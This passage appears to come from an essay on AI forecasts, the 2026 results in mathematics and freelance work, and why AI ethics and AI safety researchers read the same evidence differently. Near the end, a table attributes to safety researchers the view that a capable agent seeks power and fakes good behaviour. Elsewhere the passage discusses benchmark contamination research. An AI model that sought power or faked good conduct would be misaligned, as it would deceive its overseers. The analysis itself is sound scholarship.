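Hinton's remark about radiologists is the standard example of a failed AI forecast, but he made it seven years before he joined the AI safety cause. He later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton had predicted that one part of the job would be automated but talked as if the whole job would be. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this kind of mistake in their argument about slow adoption.

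Amodei's forecast about code went wrong in a similar way. Software can write a large share of a program's lines while engineers still decide what to build and check whether it works. Taylor therefore counts the forecast as false "in the relevant sense" and doesn't think the number of lines is a useful measure.

The early history of AI safety includes a much larger error. In 2001, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded thought that by about 2010 its own small team might build AI that surpassed humans. This is relevant to anyone who trusts his current warnings because of his long experience, although he now warns about machines built by companies, not by his own team.

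A table like the one above can only record forecasts of extinction as wrong or open, because nobody would be left to mark one correct. It therefore helps to check the smaller predictions that people make along the way. Brundage, for example, said that 2025 would bring AI capable of causing a very serious incident. Taylor found no strong sign that he was right.

*AI 2027* made many such smaller predictions. When its authors graded those for 2025, they found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the milestones are difficult to grade. In *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders on a prediction market gave a 45% chance that AI would be able to do everything taught by a computer science degree. A degree includes group projects and exams as well as programming, so people who agree about what the AI did can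 still disagree about whether it met the milestone.

A forecast that gets only the timing wrong is less mistaken than one that misjudges what AI will be able to do. One of the forecasts Taylor marked as false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each worth $1 million. An AI-assisted solution to one of them came in September 2026. The forecaster was too confident about the year but had a better idea of what was coming than most mathematicians did.

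### The olympiad medal

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison, because two groups answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other subjects. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

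One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school pupils write proofs for six difficult problems. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger records as meeting the gold standard.

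Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts were less so. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts about 3.7 times as much as the superforecasters (8.6 / 2.3), which puts 79% of their trust in the experts and 21% in the superforecasters.

One question is too little evidence to show which group forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared forecasts on all the tournament questions that had come due, and neither the superforecasters nor the experts were clearly more accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, and both had overestimated progress in climate technology. Participants who were more worried about extinction were not noticeably more or less accurate than the others. The short-term results are a good reason to expect faster AI progress than either group did in 2022, but a poor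 guide to which group is right about the end of the century.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Some sceptics would say that paid work is a better measure than an olympiad, which tests cleverness on short puzzles. Mazeika and colleagues built a test of paid work in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They collected 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, data analysis and game design, along with the client's files and the professional's finished work. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

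The best AI agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

This is hard to reconcile with the prediction in n+1 that improvement would stall. It is also the kind of evidence sceptics had asked for, since the projects are complete pieces of work that people had paid for. But the best model still failed on nearly six projects in ten, so a client who needs dependable work could not leave it to complete a project unsupervised. In 2025 it would have been right to predict that freelancers would still be better at most of this work a year later, but wrong to predict that AI would remain useless for it.

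### Who changed their mind?

Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

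Others in AI safety had first moved their forecasts later. The original *AI 2027* forecast had a rough median of 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Later in 2025, according to Taylor, Eli Lifland's median settings for the group's model gave May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. In November 2026 the group brought its date for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

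These revisions count against the idea that AI safety researchers only move their dates in the direction that suits their cause. They also show how unreliable any single date is. Lifland's estimate for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about five years in roughly one year. That may have been a reasonable response to strong new evidence, but anyone who had planned around the 2032 date would have been unpleasantly surprised, and anyone who plans around 2027 might be too.

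Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, changed his mind about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In March 2025 he bet Besiroglu of Mechanize, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that were as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He conceded less than 18 months later, after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper, but Litt expected AI to meet its standard very soon.

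In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explained what he had got wrong. He had noticed that models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and concluded that they must lack some other ability that good research requires. Some of the missing abilities were easier to acquire than he expected, and models could make up for others with what they were already superhuman at. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now thinks is false. The models' best work covers what he calls "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

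No prominent AI ethics researcher seems to have announced a comparable change. Bender's 2026 publications describe language models in much the same terms as before. But the absence of public revisions is weak evidence about what these researchers now believe. A researcher who never gave a date for AGI has none to revise, and someone who privately came to expect more of AI would have little reason to mention it in a paper on hiring software. Without public revisions, their expectations are harder to check than those of a forecaster who has publicly been wrong several times.

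### A proof that computers could check

Mathematics had the clearest evidence of 2026, because a computer can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard formula for estimating it, the hypothesis implies that for every x above 2,657

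|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π,

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by less than about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is based on an argument that earlier mathematicians had used for a simpler, related problem. That argument depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him, for instance by suggesting how long a chain of mathematical transformations had to be to replace the missing count.

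Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a machine can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis, which belongs to a shared library called Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof's steps. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

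Most of the usual objections to AI test results do not apply here. The answer could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody knew it. No evaluator had to judge the quality of the work. The problem had also been famous for more than a century before language models existed, so it was not chosen to make one look good.

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be proved so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Some of these forecasts were probably out of date, so the true expectation may have been somewhat earlier. Claude did no better, answering 0.05% when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. After the announcement, traders raised the chance that someone would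 settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier figure was too low.

### Does it count, and who controls it?

Mathematicians were still arguing about AI's abilities in June 2026. On 2 June, a group of researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of guidelines that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, accused the AI laboratories of using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death".

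By September the argument had changed. OpenAI had just released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed. The medallists began by accepting that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they objected to what companies were doing with that ability. They argued that famous problems are valuable because people develop new ideas while trying to solve them, and that students learn mathematics the same way. Large numbers of answers without clear explanations or proper credit to earlier work could, they said, damage that process. More than 7,000 people added their names within a week.

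Terence Tao signed the declaration even though he had promoted the use of AI as a research assistant and had appeared in a video for OpenAI a few months earlier. The declaration is therefore a poor example of experts refusing to admit what a machine can do. Its signatories had seen the machine's results, and most of their complaint would make no sense if they thought those results were fake.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in a crisis but did not sign the letter. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) quotes its claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Gowers replies that mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, want to understand so that they can solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong.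 He also had something to lose by admitting how capable the models were. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models succeeded without any such insight, and he writes that one of the main motivations for the group's work has disappeared.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains different objections from two other critics of the declaration. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on results too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages by many authors. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but pointed out that universities had spent decades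 rewarding people for the number of papers they published. Doğan thought it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew a harsher response. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, objected that no human could claim to understand the proof document or take responsibility for it. It added that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. No other sentence in the statement questioned the result itself, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered this objection a day later.

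Most of the statement is about power. The association calls programs that investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power in scientific research", says that a few companies control them, and demands democratic oversight. It also fears that the companies' uncontrolled growth threatens society. Concern about corporate power is typical of AI ethics, but here it depends on the programs being very capable, because programs that didn't work would not give the companies this power. The association's members accepted far stronger claims about AI's abilities than most critics had a year earlier, and this made them angrier at the companies.

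Some philosophers went on to question the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Readers can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else, but with 17 million lines of code they have to trust the checking software. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that just reading the code would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. Alpöge also had a written version, but considered it unreadable. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at about 60,000.

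Some people held the definition before the result, so they were not moving the goalposts, though that charge may be fair for anyone who adopted it afterwards. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a year earlier that he would not regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, and that he would not care that it existed. Sceptics should say, as he did, how they would react to a result before it happens.

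The choice of word also matters less than it seems. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption whatever they call Alpöge's code. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the code gives people little insight into why the hypothesis is true. But for judging how capable AI has become, it matters more that a mathematician and a language model settled the question within months, after the best mathematicians had failed to do so for more than 160 years.

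Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, accepts the result and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing", but disputes what follows from it. Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work throughout. The work also depended on Lean and on a library that hundreds of people had spent years building, and medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which had little effect outside chess.

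Marcus's point about human guidance is right for this proof but less convincing for AI mathematics in general. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that OpenAI had released more than 370 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for many other kinds of work. Marcus is more convincing when he says that progress is fastest where a machine can check the answer. Yudkowsky agrees. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, and he is alarmed because that includes making better AI.

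Aaronson (2026) also put the old insult in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, as a joke about people who still used it. Readers who missed the irony scolded him for belittling systems that had just solved such a famous mathematical problem.

The demand for understanding could become a test of capability. Doğan asked why anyone should assume that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler soon. If an AI system writes a version that a graduate student can follow, it will meet the standard that De Toffoli and Duede set, but the complaint about who owns the system will be as strong as before.

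## Why does the same evidence leave the two sides apart?

The results of 2026 changed some people's minds about AI but not others'. Honest people who reason carefully can disagree about the same evidence, so the split is not necessarily due to stubbornness or self-interest. They may disagree about what a result implies, whether the test behind it was any good, or whether to believe the people who reported it.

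### What does a new record imply?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing one's mind in response to evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 50% equals odds of 1 to 1, and 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

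In a hypothetical example, Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods lead to general AI, and Ben thinks 5%. A company then announces a record on a leading benchmark. Both think a record was 90% likely if current methods lead to general AI, but they disagree about how likely it was if those methods don't. Ana gives it 30%, because she would expect scores to stall. Ben gives it 85%, because companies work hard to beat benchmarks and would probably keep succeeding for years even with methods that stop short of general AI.

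| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a record | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06 |
| Probability after one record | 75% | 5.3% |
| Probability after five independent records | 99.6% | 6.5% |

Five records multiply Ana's odds by 243 (3 to the power of 5) and Ben's by about 1.33. They began 45 percentage points apart and are now 93 points apart, although both moved in the same direction. Ben took all five records into account, and his arithmetic is as good as Ana's. Likewise, the *AI 2027* team and Kapoor and Narayanan expected similar benchmark scores but disagreed about what those scores would mean.

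Now suppose that a model built with current methods starts an unfamiliar office job and, over six months, learns it from colleagues as well as a good new employee would. Ben had always said that if current methods were a dead end, they would fail at this kind of work, so he considers the result twenty times more likely if current methods lead to general AI than if they don't. His probability rises from 6.5% to about 58%. The kind of evidence matters more than the amount, since it would have taken more than fifty new benchmark records to raise his probability as much.

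Ana's confidence would also fall further after a contrary result. If the company had tried for a record and failed, the likelihood ratio based on her own figures would have been one seventh (0.10 / 0.70), and her 50% would have dropped to 12.5%. Ben would only have gone from 5% to 3.4%. His view depends very little on benchmarks, which is reasonable as long as it depends on some other kind of result. If he gives every possible result a ratio close to 1, no evidence can change his mind, just as no result can contradict some definitions of intelligence. An AI safety researcher who would expect a catastrophe whether models behaved well or badly has the same problem.

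Both of them should also write down their ratios in advance, or they could quietly move the goalposts after a result they dislike.

### Would endless evidence help?

If records kept coming for ever, even Ben would eventually be persuaded, because each one moves him in the same direction. Economists have a theorem that people who see the same endless series of signals will end up agreeing, provided they know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even a tiny amount of doubt about how the signals relate to the truth can leave people with a large, permanent disagreement.

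*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey of the field, has an example that shows why, adapted here to Ana and Ben. Suppose that over many years 70% of new models set a record. Ana was 99% sure that the share would be about 70% if current methods lead to general AI and about 30% if they don't, so she is now convinced that they do. Ben was 99% sure that it would be about 90% in the first case and about 50% in the second. The real figure fits neither, so he concludes that benchmarks work in some way he doesn't understand, a possibility he had given a 1% chance. In that case he thinks the share of records tells him nothing about general AI, so his view of whether current methods lead to it doesn't change. Results from another thousand models would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't bring Ana and Ben closer to agreement.

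This result is about ideal reasoners, so it can't show that AI researchers think this way, but it does show that "wait for more data" is not always good advice. Ana and Ben would do better to study what benchmark scores have predicted, for example by checking whether higher scores were followed by better work in real offices.

### Seven signals a day

Ana and Ben at least agree that the record was real. In many disputes people can't agree whether the test worked, and the best-known study of this problem comes from physics.

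Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built a detector from a large aluminium bar. He hung it in a vacuum, shielded it from ordinary vibrations, and attached crystals that turned its slightest movements into an electrical signal. A passing wave should shake two distant bars at the same moment, so he looked for signals that coincided. He also compared the recordings with a time delay between them to see how many coincidences would occur by chance.

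In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting about seven gravitational wave signals a day. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010), this was about a thousand times the rate that calculations from Einstein's theory suggested. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing.

In 1972 Harry Collins, then a graduate student in sociology, travelled around North America to interview scientists working on gravitational waves and three other topics, as he recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011). He concluded that repeating the experiment could not by itself settle whether gravitational waves had been detected. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves reach the Earth, but to know whether a detector was good, they needed to see whether it gave the right result, and they disagreed about what the right result was. Collins called this circle the experimenter's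 regress.

Physicists can usually avoid the circle because they know what a working instrument should show. A thermometer that reads 60°C in boiling water at sea level is broken. But nobody had detected a gravitational wave, and building a detector took skills that no one could fully write down. A group that found nothing might have shown that there were no waves, or only that its detector was poor. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, Feiten notes that Weber criticised all six failed replications and that Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

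The scientists therefore gave Collins other reasons for trusting an experiment, such as having worked with the experimenter before, the prestige of a university, how somebody presented results, and even nationality. Collins took this as a sign that no purely scientific standard was available. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people can use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

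In Collins's view, the dispute ended because some physicists pushed to end it. Most of those who found no waves had been cautious in print until Richard Garwin published a blunt rejection, which Collins thinks encouraged others to do the same. A member of one critical group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace". By about 1975 hardly anyone believed Weber, who defended his results until he died in 2000.

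### Can calibration break the circle?

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, thinks the physicists had good scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. Scientists can check an instrument in many ways without knowing the answer to the question they built it for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he describes a new spectrometer, which splits light into its colours. Before using it on an unknown substance, a scientist can check that it shows the familiar pattern of hydrogen.

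Weber's critics did something similar by sending pulses of known energy into their own bars. Their detectors registered the pulses, but when they switched to Weber's preferred method of analysis, they could no longer detect them, and neither could he. They also exchanged data and computer programs, and tried Weber's method on their own recordings in case it revealed waves that theirs had missed, but it didn't. They found that an error in one of Weber's programs had created false coincidences, and that he had once reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart.

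Collins replies that calibration need not have settled the question, because it assumes that an artificial pulse affects a detector the same way as a gravitational wave. One physicist did object that a push at one end of a bar differs from a wave that acts on the whole bar at once. Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration, but he accepted it. Collins adds that he never called the critics irrational.

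Franklin has the better argument about Weber. Anyone who rejected the artificial pulses would have had to explain why real waves showed up only with the method that was worse at finding the pulses. Weber did suggest that his bars might store energy that a wave could release, which would make them unusually sensitive. Franklin describes how Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by feeding pulses too weak to detect into their own bar for two months, and none became detectable. Weber could always save his claim with another assumption, but other physicists could test that one too.

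Collins is still right that calibration can break the circle only if the two sides can agree on a substitute for the real signal. The pulses were useful because nearly everyone, including Weber, accepted them as a fair substitute for gravitational waves.

### The regress in AI tests

Finding out whether a machine can reason requires a good test of reasoning, but people often judge such a test by whether its result matches what they already believe about machines. If a model passes, a sceptic can conclude that the test was too easy, and if it fails, an enthusiast can blame the wording of the questions.

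In the Winograd schema challenge, for example, a model has to say what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The designers thought that getting such sentences right required common sense, and for years most models did badly. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson 2026), reports that Ernest Davis, one of the designers, now considers many tests of common sense flawed and thinks that no reliable way of measuring it in AI exists. He may well be right, but his reasons matter. If he found the flaws by examining the questions, machines should have to pass a better test. If his main evidence is that machines passed, he is judging the test by its result, which leads back to the regress.

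The most common complaint about a high score is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. Researchers can investigate this without deciding how capable the model is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete questions and answers that nobody had shown them during the test. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

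*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) includes an experiment that resembles the physicists' calibration, because the researchers contaminated a model on purpose. One copy of a small model, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks themselves, averaged 53.3%. But a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so a higher score can come from contamination or from more clean data, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. As the paper's title suggests, the methods for detecting contamination are not fully reliable either.

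New questions are a better safeguard. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to guess the exact wording of one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A model can't easily deduce that wording from the question but may remember it. The models succeeded far less often on newly written problems than on existing benchmarks. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a finance benchmark whose creators kept its questions and answers off the public web until they released it.

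These methods can largely establish whether a model had seen the answers, but not what the test measures. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably inflated scores on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, since models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Keeping the questions secret would solve the contamination problem, but it wouldn't show whether the test measures logical reasoning.

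To calibrate a test of reasoning, researchers would need one system that both sides agree can reason and another that both agree only imitates reasoning. People are the obvious choice for the first, but a test that works for people may not work for machines. A person who passes a law exam can usually also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing, whereas a model might pass without being able to do either. Even in games, where the score is clear, Canaan and Togelius (2019) concluded in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no way of comparing people with machines is completely fair.

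Johnson thinks the two communities also learned different standards for a good test. Social scientists, whose methods influenced AI ethics, ask whether a test captures the concept it names. Computer scientists, who are more influential in AI safety, ask whether a result is robust and reproducible. If this is right, when ten laboratories get the same score on a test, one researcher can call the test excellent while another calls it worthless because it measures the wrong thing. Johnson offers this as one way of looking at the dispute and does not measure how common each attitude is. Safety researchers also worry about whether tests capture the right concept. METR, for example, has issued warnings about its own time horizons.

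Outsiders often can't judge right away whether a test was fair. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), companies report most of the scores of leading models themselves, and independent checks follow weeks or months later. By then people may have made up their minds, or the company may have released another model. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that choosing the tasks for a test involves ethical values. A test of olympiad problems and a test of benefits appeals could rank the same models differently, and statistics can't determine which ability deserves more attention.

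People can at least choose their standards before they see the scores. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed that a test of general intelligence should contain no tasks that the system or its developers know in advance, and that it should account for how much practice the system has had. Those conditions are demanding, but they were published years before the models of 2026, so they can't have been invented to dismiss those models.

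### When distrust feeds on disagreement

Even a good test does little to persuade someone who distrusts the people who ran it. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) asked whether such distrust could permanently divide a community in which everyone is honest and wants the truth. Their motivating example was a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some doctors believe it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and treat patients for much longer, but most doctors disagree. Both groups want patients to get better and can read the same studies, but one group dismisses the other as quacks and is in turn suspected of serving industry.

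O'Connor and Weatherall built a computer model in which scientists choose between two options, such as medical treatments. The scientists know that treatment A works half the time and that treatment B is either slightly better or slightly worse, but they don't know that B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those above 50% try B a fixed number of times and report the results, while those below 50% use A, which produces no new evidence. Every scientist sees all the reported results.

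If the scientists trust each other completely, they always end up agreeing, usually that B is better. Sometimes a run of bad luck makes everyone give up on B too early.

O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on agreement. Let d be the distance between two scientists' beliefs, from 0 to 1, and let m be a number that determines how quickly trust falls with distance. In the simpler version of the model, the rule amounts to

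new belief = (1 − D) × belief with full trust + D × old belief,

where D is m × d, but never more than 1. If D is 0, a scientist accepts a colleague's result completely, and if D is 1, she ignores it.

Suppose that m is 2, and that one scientist is 60% confident in B while another is 30% confident. The first tries B ten times and it works seven times, which raises her confidence to 88%. If the second scientist fully trusted this result, her confidence would rise from 30% to 68%. But their initial confidence levels differ by 0.3, so D is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and she moves only 40% of the way, to about 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 43. For the next result, D is 0.86, so the second scientist moves only 14% of the way. If the gap reaches 50 points, she will ignore the first scientist's results.

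Permanent camps can form only if m is greater than 1. When m is exactly 1, the community always agrees eventually, but takes two or three times as long as with full trust. When m is 1.1, a scientist who is 4% confident in B ignores one who is 99% confident, and the two can disagree for ever. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of the simulated communities split, 40% agreed on the better treatment and 10% agreed on the worse one. These percentages depend on the chosen settings, so they can't be used to estimate how often real sciences split. More distrust also generally left more scientists with the wrong belief. In a harsher version of the model, scientists treat an opponent's result as a reason to believe the opposite, and the sceptics' confidence in B falls below 1%.

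The scientists who doubt B also never test it, so they depend on reports from people they distrust. Something like this could happen in AI. A researcher who thinks language models are useless has little reason to spend months testing what the newest one can do. A safety researcher who thinks welfare software is irrelevant to AGI will rarely see how often confident claims about AI turn out to be wrong in a benefits office. The sceptics in the model are wrong only because O'Connor and Weatherall made B the better treatment, so the model can't show which side is wrong about AI.

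The model leaves out important parts of this dispute. Its scientists all want the same thing, whereas AI researchers may disagree about which problems deserve attention. The scientists also agree on whether a treatment worked, while people dispute whether an AI system has succeeded at a test. They are all equally skilled, and none tries to mislead anyone. Real sources can mislead, so ignoring one can be wise. In 1954, tobacco companies set up a research committee that spread misleading results about smoking, and O'Connor and Weatherall discuss another model in which scientists do better if they can discount such a source. The same caution makes sense with AI companies' announcements.

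The original model also covers only one question. A sequel, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), models scientists who consider several questions and trust each other according to how much they agree across all of them. A disagreement about one subject can then weaken trust on another. An ethics researcher who thinks a colleague is badly wrong about extinction might also discount that colleague's unrelated measurements of how well AI can program.

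### What would narrow the gap?

If the two sides mainly disagree about likelihoods, further benchmark records will do little to bring them together. Both sides need to find results they agree would be much more likely if one side were right than if the other were, and write down how much more likely before the results arrive. Ana and Ben might choose the office job and agree on the employer, the length of the trial and what counts as doing well.

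If the regress is the main obstacle, the two sides have to agree on the test before anyone knows the results. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) describes how physicists in later searches for gravitational waves had fake signals secretly inserted into their data, so that they could practise for a real discovery. Someone testing AI models could likewise secretly include one that had memorised some of the answers, to check whether the evaluators could detect the contamination. The two sides would still have to agree on what the questions measured.

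If distrust is the main obstacle, who delivers the evidence matters most. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the research. In their model, m sets how quickly trust falls as beliefs differ. When m is 2, a scientist who is 10% confident in a claim ignores evidence from one who is 90% confident, but both give a little weight to evidence from someone who is 50% confident. Results that people can check for themselves, such as machine-checked proofs, would help even more.

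An experiment could show which of these problems is the largest. Researchers from both communities would read about an AI test and rate how fair it was, half of them before learning the score and half afterwards. Some would read that a company ran the test, and others that a university did. Everyone would also estimate how likely the score was if current methods lead to general AI, and how likely it was if they don't. If sceptics who knew the score was high rated the test as less fair than sceptics who didn't, that would suggest the regress. Different ratings for the company and the university would suggest distrust. If knowing the score and who ran the test made little difference, but the two communities gave very different likelihoods, they could focus their debate on those likelihoods.

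## Do disciplines resist evidence, and does that explain this case?

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben each had their own expectations about AI, but researchers form theirs partly by learning from teachers, reviewers and colleagues which results to take seriously. Sociologists and historians of science have studied how this can make a discipline slow to accept a discovery. Both sides of the AI dispute use rough versions of this idea, with one side accusing the other of "AI denial" and the other comparing AGI to a conspiracy theory.

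Scholarly accounts of how disciplines resist evidence fit both the AI ethics and AI safety communities fairly well. They help explain why opinions change slowly in each, but they can't show which one is wrong about how capable AI will become.

### Six reasons to ignore a discovery

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in *Science*. He thought that scholars had studied religious and ideological opposition to science but had paid too little attention to opposition from scientists themselves. He found several causes of this resistance, some in scientists' ideas and others in the way they organise their work.

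The most obvious cause of resistance to evidence is attachment to an existing theory. When Louis Pasteur argued in the 1850s that living organisms cause fermentation, the chemist Justus von Liebig, who had a purely chemical explanation, rejected the idea for years. Fixed ideas about method can also cause resistance. Lord Kelvin struggled to accept James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light because he couldn't make a mechanical model of it. Religious belief influenced some early geologists, who looked for traces of Noah's flood in the rocks.

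Professional standing matters too. The British Association once rejected a paper whose author's name had been left off, then found merit in it after learning that the famous physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it. Specialists may ignore outsiders, as many doctors ignored Pasteur because he was a chemist. Learned societies and senior scientists can also block a newcomer's work. In 1845 John Waterston, a little-known engineer, sent the Royal Society a paper that anticipated much of the modern theory of gases. A referee called it nonsense, and it stayed in the archives until Rayleigh found it more than forty years later.

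All six causes have plausible counterparts in both AI communities, although nobody has measured how much any of them matters.

| Cause of resistance | Possible case in AI ethics | Possible case in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Existing theory | A system trained on text can't understand anything, so a good answer must be imitation | A capable agent will seek power, so good behaviour must be temporary or faked |
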